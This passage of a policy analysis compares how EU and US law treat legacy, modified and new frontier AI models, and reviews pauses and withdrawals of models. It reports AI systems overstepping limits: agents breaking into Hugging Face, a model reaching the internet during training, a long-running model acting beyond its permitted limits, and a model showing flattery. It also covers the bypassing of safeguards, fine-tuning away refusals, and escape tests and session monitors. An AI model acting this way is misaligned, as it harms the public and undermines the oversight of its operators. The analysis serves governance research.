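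A company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider with its own duties only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the European Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. It chose computing power because companies can estimate it fairly easily, and it set the limit as a fraction of the original's because training on the same additional data takes more computing power for a larger model.

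A company modifying another company's model that was trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would exceed the limit only if it used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which is enough to train from scratch a model presumed to have systemic risk. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently exceed the limit and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

If the modifying company does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the guidelines set the limit at a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Oddly, a company that uses 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to modify the model in the last paragraph stays below the limit if the original developer has published the figure. If the developer has kept the figure secret and nobody can estimate it, the same modification exceeds the limit and can create legal duties for the modifying company.

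The European Commission treats a model's life as beginning with its large pre-training run. Any later development by the provider or on its behalf, before or after release, "forms part of the same model's lifecycle rather than giving rise to new models". The one-third test does not apply to these changes.

In April 2025, the Commission consulted on stricter draft guidelines. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* explains that, under the draft, a provider that modified its own model would have produced a distinct model if the modification used more than about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, a third of what the draft required for a general-purpose model. That would have covered many ordinary updates. According to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, the draft also treated a second large pre-training run by the same company as producing a distinct model. This probably remains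 true, since the final guidelines treat such a run as the start of a model's lifecycle.

The broad definition of a model helps safety. Once the duties apply, a provider is responsible for its updates and must keep its documentation current to cover them. It must also assess systemic risk continuously, from the start of pre-training until the model is no longer in use. But until August 2027, the definition also appears to let a heavily updated model keep its predecessor's date, so a provider that wants more time has a reason to build on an old model instead of training a new one.

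Computing power is also a poor measure of how dangerous a change is. Someone with a copy of a model's weights can often use a tiny fraction of the original computing power to train it to stop refusing harmful requests. The resulting model may be much riskier, but the computing power used to change it is far below the one-third limit. The Commission could still find a significant change in systemic risk, since the limit is only indicative, but a company that looked only at the number would conclude that it had no duties.

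Experts working with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, proposed measuring the change in behaviour instead. Evaluators would run the same tests on the original and modified models, and classify the modified model as new if it behaved differently enough. This would detect the removal of refusals even when it took little compute, and would exclude training that used a lot of compute but changed behaviour little. The method would also work for a provider's own updates.

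It is hard to decide which behaviour to test and how large a difference matters. A model may write better poetry without becoming more dangerous, while a slight improvement at one step of a cyberattack may enable it to complete the whole attack. A company could also test behaviour only after training, whereas it can plan its computing budget in advance. It would be sensible to use computing power as an early warning and behaviour as the final test, at least for models with systemic risk.

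### A new version of an exempt model

Under the guidelines, someone who modifies an old model can have duties before its original provider does. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) notes that the rules seem to apply from 2 August 2025 to a third party that significantly changes a legacy model, at least with respect to the modification. The original provider has until August 2027 to comply.

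Critics have a good case that a model's original provider should have to comply before a company that modifies the model does. The provider knows most about the model, and the second company may need facts that the provider does not yet have to document. The problem is modest for an ordinary model, because the second company has to document only its own changes and training data. It is much worse for a model with systemic risk, because the European Commission presumes that a heavily modified version also has systemic risk, and the second company then has to assess and reduce the risks of the resulting model. Most of those risks may come from the original, which nobody has yet had to assess under the Act.

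The defence is that whoever heavily modifies a model should deal with the risks this creates, since the original provider could not have foreseen them. That justifies putting duties on the company that modifies the model, but not waiting two years to put duties on the original provider.

### Four models and their dates

Larch 4 illustrates how these rules fit together. Suppose its company released it in the EU in June 2025, after training it with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and has not changed it since. In September 2026, the company releases an update, Larch 4.1, which took another 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That month, another company that has licensed Larch 4's weights also uses 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to modify the model and releases the result as Tamarack. In November 2026, the first company releases Larch 5, trained from scratch with 10²⁶ FLOP.

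| Model | When the duties apply | What the provider must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Larch 4, unchanged | By 2 August 2027 | Everything required for systemic risk, but no retraining that is not feasible; disclose and justify missing information |
| Larch 4.1, the provider's update | Probably by 2 August 2027, as part of the same model | The same as for Larch 4, with documents that cover the update |
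| Tamarack, another company's modification | From release, with earlier notice to the Commission | Document the modification and its data; assess and reduce systemic risk, report incidents and secure the model |
| Larch 5, trained from scratch | From release, with notice to the Commission and risk assessment during development | Everything required for systemic risk |

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the relevant threshold. Larch 5's company must estimate the computing power before the large training run starts, so it may have to give notice many months before release. Tamarack exceeds the one-third limit because 1.2 is 40% of 3.

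Larch 4.1 and Tamarack could be almost identical, with the same base and the same amount of further training. Yet Tamarack has duties immediately, while Larch 4.1 probably has eleven more months. The Commission's guidelines imply that Larch 4.1 keeps the original model's date, but a court might decide that a heavily retrained model should not.

In section 1, testers found in August 2026 that Larch 4 and Larch 5 could both complete thirty hacking tasks. Under Article 111, the finding would matter immediately for Larch 5, whose provider must assess systemic risk throughout development. The same duty would not yet apply to Larch 4, which already has two million users. But the public chatbot built on Larch 4 would have to mark its output by 2 December 2026, so for most of a year the law would require a label on the model's text but no assessment of whether the model helps people hack into hospitals.

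### Re-testing under the Code of Practice

The Act requires providers to evaluate models with systemic risk but leaves most of the details to the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta signed none of it. Companies that have not signed must still comply with the Act and show the Commission that their own methods are adequate.

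Under the July 2025 version of the Code, a signatory completes a full assessment before releasing a model with systemic risk. During development, it runs lighter tests at points set in advance, for example after a certain amount of training or when more people get access. It describes the results in a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

The Code is more useful for released models than the company policies in section 3. A signatory must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the model's risk no longer holds. Those grounds can include new tools, a serious incident, or a material improvement in testing methods. If the company deliberately makes a change that requires an update, it must finish the new assessment before the change reaches the market. It must also send an updated report on each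 of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or the company will release a more capable one within a month.

Larch 4's jump from eighteen tasks to thirty would probably require an update, because better testing had undermined the original assessment. The exception for unchanged models waives only the routine six-monthly report. The Code can therefore require a provider to reassess a deployed system, but it sets no numerical threshold for withdrawing it and lets each company define its own levels of acceptable risk.

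The Code also has a lighter procedure for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The provider has to show that the new model raises no materially different risks, that it scores at most negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant tests, and that no known difference from the reference model is likely to increase the risk. The provider can then skip the six-monthly updates and the independent outside evaluation it would otherwise need.

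A reference model must normally have gone through the full assessment. But the Code also accepts one that was on the market before the Code was published, if the provider knows enough about it and has no other reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. A provider could then use a lenient standard for Larch 4 to justify Larch 5 (see section 4). The ban on higher scores limits the damage but does little if the old model was already too dangerous and nobody had tested it properly. It would be safer to accept an old model as a reference only after a full assessment with current methods.

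### Models used only inside a company

Most of the Act's duties depend on a provider placing a model on the EU market, so it matters whether a model used only by the company's own staff can count as placed on the market. The definition of placing on the market refers to supplying a model "for distribution or use" in the course of a commercial activity. On an ordinary reading, a company does not supply a model to itself. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

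The European Commission takes a wider view of what counts as placing a model on the market. Its examples include a model used for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. This reading would cover a bank that trained its own large model and used it internally to decide on loans, even if no customer ever used the model directly.

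The law is less clear when an AI developer uses an unreleased model to write code or help train its successor. The company could say this is research. Supporters of wider coverage could answer that the developer's products now depend on the model's work, and that the model's worst risks, such as theft or escape, exist whether or not customers have access to it. The Commission calls for case-by-case assessment, but a court might reject its interpretation.

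The dispute matters less if the company later releases the model, because the Commission counts the model's life from pre-training onwards. Larch 5's provider could not defend careless internal testing by saying that the model was not yet for sale. The gap in supervision is widest for a model that never leaves the company. By not releasing its most dangerous model, a developer would be acting cautiously towards the public, but it might also avoid the EU's supervision.

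In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation (see section 3). If OpenAI had never intended to release any of the models involved, the Commission would first have had to argue that the Act applied.

### The Commission's powers and their first use

Providers of new general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not punish them for failing to comply until 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now request documents, evaluate models, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

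Articles 91 to 93 of the Act set out these powers roughly in order of severity. The Commission first asks for information. If the answers are insufficient, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model and demand access to it through an interface or other technical means, including the source code. It can then require the provider to comply or to reduce a serious risk that the evaluation found. As a last resort, it can restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

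*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

The Omnibus also put the AI Office in charge of most AI systems built by the developer of the underlying model or by a company in the same corporate group, such as a chatbot from a leading AI company. For these systems, the amended Act (on EUR-Lex) allows officials to enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. The Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that obstructs an investigation or ignores a decision. It must also publish its decisions on violations and on commitments that it makes binding, which would give outsiders more information than most company policies do.

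These powers are weaker against legacy models. The Commission probably cannot fine Larch 4's provider before August 2027 for failing to meet duties that do not yet apply. It might still evaluate the model over a suspected systemic risk and then order restrictions. The wording of those powers refers to the risk, not the model's age. A provider would surely contest such an order, and no court has ruled on the question.

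The Commission first used its investigative powers in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests covered safety, security, independent evaluation and how companies monitor their models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Mondaq reports that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks about compliance.

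In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about recent safety incidents. It asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have fined any provider of a general-purpose model under the Act or ordered any such model off the market. Four months is a short time for an investigation, so this is only weak evidence that it is reluctant to act. But the Commission is under political pressure. Soares reports that after the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and warned of severe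 consequences.

Campaigners want the Commission to move faster. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably shape enforcement for years. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to support the full range of measures, including evaluations, removal from the market and fines. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including how much computing power a company has used. Without that capacity, the Commission could not reliably tell whether a modified model had crossed the one-third limit.

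## American rules for new, modified and existing systems

American law has no equivalent of the EU's Article 111, which sets separate dates for old and new products. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced AI models, and each applies to any model trained with enough computing power, whatever its release date. Many older models probably aren't covered because they were trained with too little. Companies must also publish a report when they release a new or heavily modified model, but not for one already in service.

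### The 2023 order and California's vetoed bill

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the federal government about the training and safety testing of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. No model then on the market was known to have used that much computing power, so in practice the requirement applied to future models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but it inspired the high computing thresholds in later state bills, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine American and international frameworks by the think tank CSIS.

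Also in 2023, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, was drafting a federal licensing scheme for advanced AI and planned to exempt open models that developers had already released. One of its staff, giving a personal opinion, said that the aim was to stop open models from becoming more capable, and that nobody could recall the existing ones. That last reason would not apply to a hosted model such as Larch 4.

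California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to the law firm ZwillGen, it would have required safety procedures before training, annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. The shutdown duty was one of the most controversial parts, and Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September. CSIS found no such duty in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York. The duty would have been a start toward a remediation level, which also requires the company to know when to shut a model down.

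### California's SB 53

Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. A company that has trained or started to train such a model is a "frontier developer". It is a "large" one if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

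A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A smaller developer's report contains little more than basic product information, such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property.

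California's SB 53 does not define a substantial modification. Each large developer must explain in its own published safety framework how it decides what counts as one, so two companies could make the same update to similar models and only one might have to publish a report. When one company modifies another's model, the European Commission starts from a threshold of a third of the computing power used to train the original.

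Other duties have no cut-off date, so they also cover frontier models that were in service before 2026. A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework that covers all its frontier models and describes its capability thresholds, safeguards and security. Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident puts lives at imminent risk. Frontier developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

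The law does not expressly require a company to retest an old model. Suppose Larch 4 were large enough to count as a frontier model when its score rose from eighteen tasks to thirty. The company would not need a new transparency report, because it had not modified the model. It would not have an incident to report either, since almost every kind of incident in the statute involves actual harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. At most, the company might have to correct its public claims. If its website still described the hacking risk as low, a court would have to decide whether a statement that was true at release had become misleading.

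A company's own framework could fill this gap. SB 53 allows "multiple-tiered thresholds" and requires large developers to follow the frameworks they write. If a company published a remediation level for its deployed models and then ignored it, the attorney general could sue. The law can therefore make a voluntary two-level standard enforceable, which also gives companies a reason not to publish one.

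SB 53 deals well with part of the moving-baseline problem in section 4. A developer may disregard the risk from information that people can easily find elsewhere, but only if the other source is not a foundation model. Larch 5's developer therefore cannot excuse the model's answers by showing that Larch 4 or a rival's chatbot gives the same ones.

California also covers internal use more clearly than the EU does. Use by a company's own staff does not count as deployment, so it does not trigger a transparency report. But a large developer's framework must cover the risks of internal use, and the company must send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks, normally every three months.

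Only large developers face civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, a $1 million penalty equals 0.005% of its revenue, compared with the EU's maximum of 3%.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. The amended law closely follows California's, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amended law defines large developers by revenue instead of computing power.

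The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same computing threshold as SB 53 and requires the same report for a new or substantially modified model. Companies have to report incidents faster, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred.

New York also has a rule that covers models already in service. From January 2027, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. Because of the word "operate", a company will need a statement for a model it released in 2025 and still runs. But the statement lists only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, so the paperwork is the same however dangerous the model is. A company that doesn't file can be penalized $1,000 a day. The state office in charge can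 also consider further reporting rules, and could perhaps use them to obtain new test results for old models.

Illinois enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. It requires large developers to file a disclosure statement from 1 January 2027 and to have a safety framework from 1 January 2028. It gives no separate date for release reports and incident reports, which probably begin in January 2027, when new Illinois laws ordinarily take effect. If so, during 2027 Illinois will require developers to summarize risk assessments made under a safety framework that it does not yet require them to have. Most large developers will already have a framework because of California's law.

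Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. A company must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the findings. The auditor can read the unredacted documents. Its report covers whether the company has substantially complied, where it has departed from the rules and how well its internal controls work. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

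Because the audit happens every year, it can cover old models long after their release reports are out of date. An auditor could check, for example, whether a company still uses the filters that its framework promises for a three-year-old model. But the audit measures compliance with the framework rather than safety, so if the framework has no remediation level, the auditor has nothing to compare Larch 4's new score with.

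The Illinois General Assembly chose the same maximum penalties as New York, and a company that skips the audit can incur them.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Disclosure statement 1 January 2027; framework and audits 1 January 2028 |
| New or substantially modified frontier model | Public report by the time of release | The same | The same, with machine-readable risk summaries |
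| Frontier model already in service | Framework; incident reports within 15 days | Framework; incident reports within 72 hours; disclosure statement every two years | Framework; incident reports within 72 hours; disclosure statement every year; annual audit |
| Maximum penalty for large developers | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | The same as New York |

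### Size instead of age

Based on the training figures in section 5, Larch 4 falls outside all three laws. Its developer used 3 × 10²⁵ operations, less than a third of the American threshold of 10²⁶. The update to Larch 4.1 brings the total to 4.2 × 10²⁵, which is still below the threshold. Larch 5 took exactly 10²⁶ operations. The laws apply only above that number, so they would cover Larch 5 after any further fine-tuning.

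The company would then have to publish a risk summary for Larch 5 but not for Larch 4, although both models complete thirty hacking tasks. This looks like grandfathering, but unlike the European grace period it has no end date. It also discourages companies less from improving old models, because the owner of Larch 4.1 could use almost twice the computing power of the original training run to improve it further before the laws applied.

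California's legislators recognised the gap and wrote into SB 53 that models behind the frontier may pose a catastrophic risk in future, which may require more legislation. They also told the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions so that they apply to models "at the frontier". If the legislature then raised the threshold, the law could stop covering some models already in use, even though they were no safer than before.

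The laws also leave out many companies that run or change other developers' models. Firms that only use, host or build on someone else's model are not frontier developers in New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A company that took a frontier model's weights and used little computing power to train away its refusals would probably not qualify either, because the definition refers to the computing power the company itself has used.

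### Rules that cover systems already in use

Another California law does apply to existing systems, depending on their release date. According to a summary on CalMatters, developers had until 1 January 2026 to publish documentation of the training data behind generative AI systems released since 1 January 2022. A company can comply without changing any of those systems.

The federal government has gone further with the AI it uses itself. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21 on "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that could have significant effects when an agency uses it. If such a system is not performing properly, the agency must have a plan to discontinue it until it complies. If the agency cannot adequately reduce the risk, it must stop using the system.

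Agencies had 365 days to document their minimum safeguards for high-impact AI, according to *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. The deadline therefore fell in April 2026. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement, but the agency must publish the waiver and report it to OMB.

This is a single standard with a deadline, which allows half as much time as the EU gave older general-purpose models. An agency can also stop using a system more easily than a developer can withdraw one. If a benefits office stops using a chatbot, the developer can keep serving everyone else, so the government does not have to weigh the losses of millions of other customers. The office's staff and claimants may still suffer if it has no replacement.

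The Council on Criminal Justice has issued non-binding guidance with a more detailed procedure for systems that criminal justice agencies already use. An agency first sorts its systems by urgency. It should immediately assess any that influence detention, sentencing or release, monitor individuals, or have caused complaints, errors or legal challenges. Systems that process sensitive data, have had significant updates or are close to contract renewal come next, and low-impact administrative tools can wait for a regular review. Contract renewal is a sensible time for a review because the agency can change its supplier or terms more cheaply then than mid-contract.

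The agency then asks whether it would approve the system if someone proposed it today (see section 1), and the answer leads to one of four outcomes:

| Result of the assessment | What the agency does |
| --- | --- |
| Passes with current safeguards | Keeps the system and monitors it |
| Passes, but needs more safeguards | Sets a timetable for adding them |
| "Generally Avoid" if proposed today | Looks for alternatives and plans a move to one; if there are none, keeps the system with the strongest safeguards and renews the contract only after senior review |
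| Prohibited | Stops operating the system |

Suppose a county bought software in 2019 that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend, and a new assessment puts it in the "Generally Avoid" category. Another county should normally not buy the same software, but the first county may keep it if it can find no alternative. The test is the same for both, but the consequence is milder for the system already in use. This exception does not apply to prohibited systems, much as there is none for models above the cap on catastrophic harm in section 4.

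I doubt "no alternatives" is a strong enough condition. An agency that doesn't want to change can nearly always find a reason to reject the other products, and it may not consider doing the work without software. The procedure does require a written decision that states who approved it and when the next assessment is due, which makes it harder for a temporary exception to become permanent. For substantial-risk systems, the Council on Criminal Justice recommends a new assessment every year. If the new assessment moves a system into a higher risk category, the agency should immediately start putting the stricter requirements in place.

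### Regulating the company instead of the model

The three state laws combine a computing-power test for the model with a revenue test for the company. If lawmakers dropped the model test, every company above a certain size would have to manage the risk from everything it builds, and nobody would need to decide whether Larch 4 is too old for the rules or whether Larch 4.1 is a new model.

Many precautions that protect the public are shared across a company's models. The same security team usually guards all the weights, so a thief who gets past it may be able to steal both old and new models. A duty on the company would also cover internal deployment and models that are dangerous despite their small size, and it would remove the reason to build on an old model just to keep that model's date. Revenue is also easy to check. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to consider whether outsiders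 can verify a definition and whether a company can know before training that it will be covered, and a revenue test does fairly well on both.

But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and few customers could train a model as capable as Larch 5 and have only the lighter duties. The revenue test also takes effect slowly. A company whose revenue passes $500 million in March 2028 will not count as large until January 2029, and its audit duty in Illinois will not begin until April 2029.

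A developer can also sell a model or go out of business. If Larch 5's developer sold it, the buyer would apparently not be a frontier developer under California's definition, because the buyer did not train the model, even though the public would face the same risk. If a developer publishes a model's weights and later goes bankrupt, no company is left for the rule to bind, but copies of the model remain in use.

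Even a well-run company needs to know when a model has become too dangerous. Without a remediation level, it could record that Larch 4 completes thirty tasks, report this to its board and still leave the model online. It seems better to make the company responsible for duties such as security, incident reporting and record-keeping, and to keep separate limits for its models. A model's age would then matter only when setting those limits.

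### Federal action in 2026

CSIS reports that the United States still had no national law on frontier models at the end of June 2026. In March, the White House recommended that Congress pass a light national law that would override existing and future state AI laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Congress could therefore remove the state duties for both old and new models, and a replacement law would need to specify which existing systems it covered.

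The Trump administration briefly considered a stricter rule for new models after Anthropic's limited release of Mythos in April. One of the president's economic advisers spoke of models reaching the public only "after they've been proven safe". The order issued in June instead offers companies a voluntary way to give the government access to their models before deployment. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced models, also has testing agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. CSIS describes these arrangements as being for models that companies have not yet released.

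On 12 June the government also used export controls to block access to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, for anyone who was not a US citizen. Some organisations had been using Mythos since April, so officials restricted a model already in use without needing a new AI law. However, the restriction depended on the user's citizenship, not on a published level of risk that other developers could have used to predict when their own models would be restricted.

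## Pausing, withdrawing and restoring models

Between April 2025 and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic withdrew, paused or held back AI models at least eight times. Export controls on Fable and Mythos forced one interruption, and the companies chose the others themselves. They usually explained why they had stopped, but said much less about the conditions for starting again. This gap mattered most in September 2026, when OpenAI released a model it had placed at its highest level of danger.

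### Two plans from 2023

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) covers both stopping and restarting models that turn out to be dangerous after release. Tests before release may have missed the danger, or people may have made the model more capable since, for example by giving it new tools.

The mildest corrections limit who can use the model and how much. A company can block particular users, close the model to everyone except approved customers, or cap the number of requests per hour. It can also restrict what the model does by filtering its answers, switching off fine-tuning or preventing it from browsing the web. The most severe correction is shutdown, which ranges from taking the model off the market to destroying it. A company can also promise not to redeploy the model until it passes an independent review.

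Larch 4's owner could combine these measures by blocking hacking requests from the public, keeping full access for approved hospital security teams, and limiting how long the model works unattended. Most of the two million users would hardly notice. A shutdown would break the products that other firms have built on Larch 4 and send customers to competitors, and it could cause deaths in some industries.

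Models become harder to withdraw the longer they are in use. Microsoft shut down its Tay chatbot after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days, before anyone depended on either. O'Brien and his co-authors worried that companies would be less willing to withdraw models that many other products use. They recommended that companies prepare before release by setting the triggers for each correction, writing the right to make corrections into customers' contracts, and arranging a fallback for critical services, such as an older model or human staff. Some triggers should work automatically, because a failure may spread before a committee can meet.

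*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, covers how developers would resume work after a pause. According to Lawfare's summary, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it. Other developers are told and pause work on similar models. The developers then investigate the dangerous capability and reduce the risk, and they resume work once the models meet defined safety thresholds. The scheme sets a higher bar for resuming than for pausing, but it does not specify what protection would be adequate for each capability.

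American competition law is an obstacle to AI developers coordinating a pause. According to Lawfare, such a pause would be automatically illegal if a court treated it as an agreement to restrict output, although the risk depends on how much commitment the scheme requires. None of the eight interruptions appears to have been a coordinated pause.

### Why published weights escape correction

O'Brien and his co-authors excluded models with published weights from their plan because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable. Almost every correction requires the developer to control users' access to the model, and a developer can't cap requests or filter answers when the model runs on someone else's computer.

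Published weights of one model can also make another company's hosted model more dangerous. In one of the invented cases in *Deployment corrections*, somebody leaks the weights of a capable model, and people use it to defeat the filters on a rival company's hosted model. The rival removes all access to its own model, even for approved customers, because attackers might break into their accounts. It then obtains a copy of the leaked model, trains its defences against it, tests them and restores service, perhaps after outsiders have certified the tests. So a company may need to reassess a deployed system because another developer's model has become available, even if its own model and customers have not changed.

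### Seven of the interruptions compared

| Model and stage | Finding | Action | Length | Published evidence for restarting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, released | An update in April 2025 made it excessively flattering | OpenAI restored the previous version | The update lasted a few days | The previous version's own record |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released | In June 2026 researchers got past some of Fable 5's safeguards | Anthropic suspended both models after a government order | 19 days for Fable 5; less for some users of Mythos 5 | A new filter blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases |
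| OpenAI's long-running model, internal use | It acted outside its permitted limits | OpenAI suspended staff access | Not disclosed | Reruns of a small set of past failures, without figures |
| OpenAI's latest models, in training | The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 | OpenAI paused some training | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | New security and monitoring requirements |
| OpenAI's most capable models, training and internal use | A model in training reached the internet in September 2026 | OpenAI paused training and internal use | 11 days | A test in which AI agents tried to escape |
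| GPT-6.1 Astra, not yet released | Unauthorised behaviour | OpenAI shelved the release in September 2026 | Apparently continuing in early December | None so far |
| Anthropic's next model, before training | No incident | Anthropic postponed training in November 2026 | At least six weeks | None so far |

The remaining interruption was a narrower one in August 2026, when Anthropic paused some of its training environments.

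### Released models: GPT-4o and Fable 5

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. Users soon complained that the model praised almost anything they wrote, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The update had done well in the company's tests, but none of them specifically tracked flattery.

A rollback is the easiest correction to justify because the company returns to a version people already know. It wouldn't help with Larch 4, which has not changed since release and has no safer version to go back to.

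The suspension of Fable 5 was more disruptive. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026 together with Mythos 5. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. On 12 June, export controls barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

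The government's letter did not give a detailed reason. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of the model's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code that demonstrated an attack. Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could produce the demonstration.

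Anthropic objected to the order the day it arrived. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it argued that a narrow way around the safeguards should not be enough to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It said that no company can currently make its safeguards perfect, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry.

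Anthropic's objection is convincing on the threshold for withdrawing a model. If one borderline failure were enough, every model would qualify for withdrawal, and the rule couldn't distinguish dangerous models from safe ones. The comparison with other models also helps in judging how much harm a suspension would prevent, but it doesn't settle how much harm is acceptable. Anthropic wrote that its safeguards made Fable 5's risks comparable to those of models already in use, which is reassuring only if the risks of those models are acceptable.

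The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Some American organisations had already regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved this on 26 June. Before restoring Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. According to Anthropic, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The new filter also interrupts harmless programming work more often.

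This evidence is better than that for most of the other restarts because it includes a measured result and outside testing. But because the filter targets one technique, the evidence mainly shows that this technique no longer works. It is also unclear what the government required. If the old safeguards were already extraordinarily strong, it is hard to say why the model had to be offline for 19 days.

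Anthropic has since proposed a way to score such failures and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The score would depend on how much the failure adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker needs to do, and how easily other people could find the technique. Anthropic promises to start putting preliminary protections in place for the most severe failures as soon as it has confirmed their severity. The published proposal does not set a score at which the companies would restrict or withdraw a model. If they agreed on one, the scoring system could become a remediation level for safeguards.

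### A model that only staff could use

In 2026 OpenAI gave a limited number of staff access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. It sometimes acted outside the limits they had set, so OpenAI suspended access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed the suspension on 20 July, several weeks after staff had regained access.

OpenAI had built new tests from the failures and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It had also added a monitor that follows the whole session, because steps that look harmless individually can add up to something nobody would have approved. The monitor can pause the session and prompt the user to review it.

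OpenAI checked the monitor by recreating a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. The company did not say how many situations it recreated or how many actions the safeguards missed.

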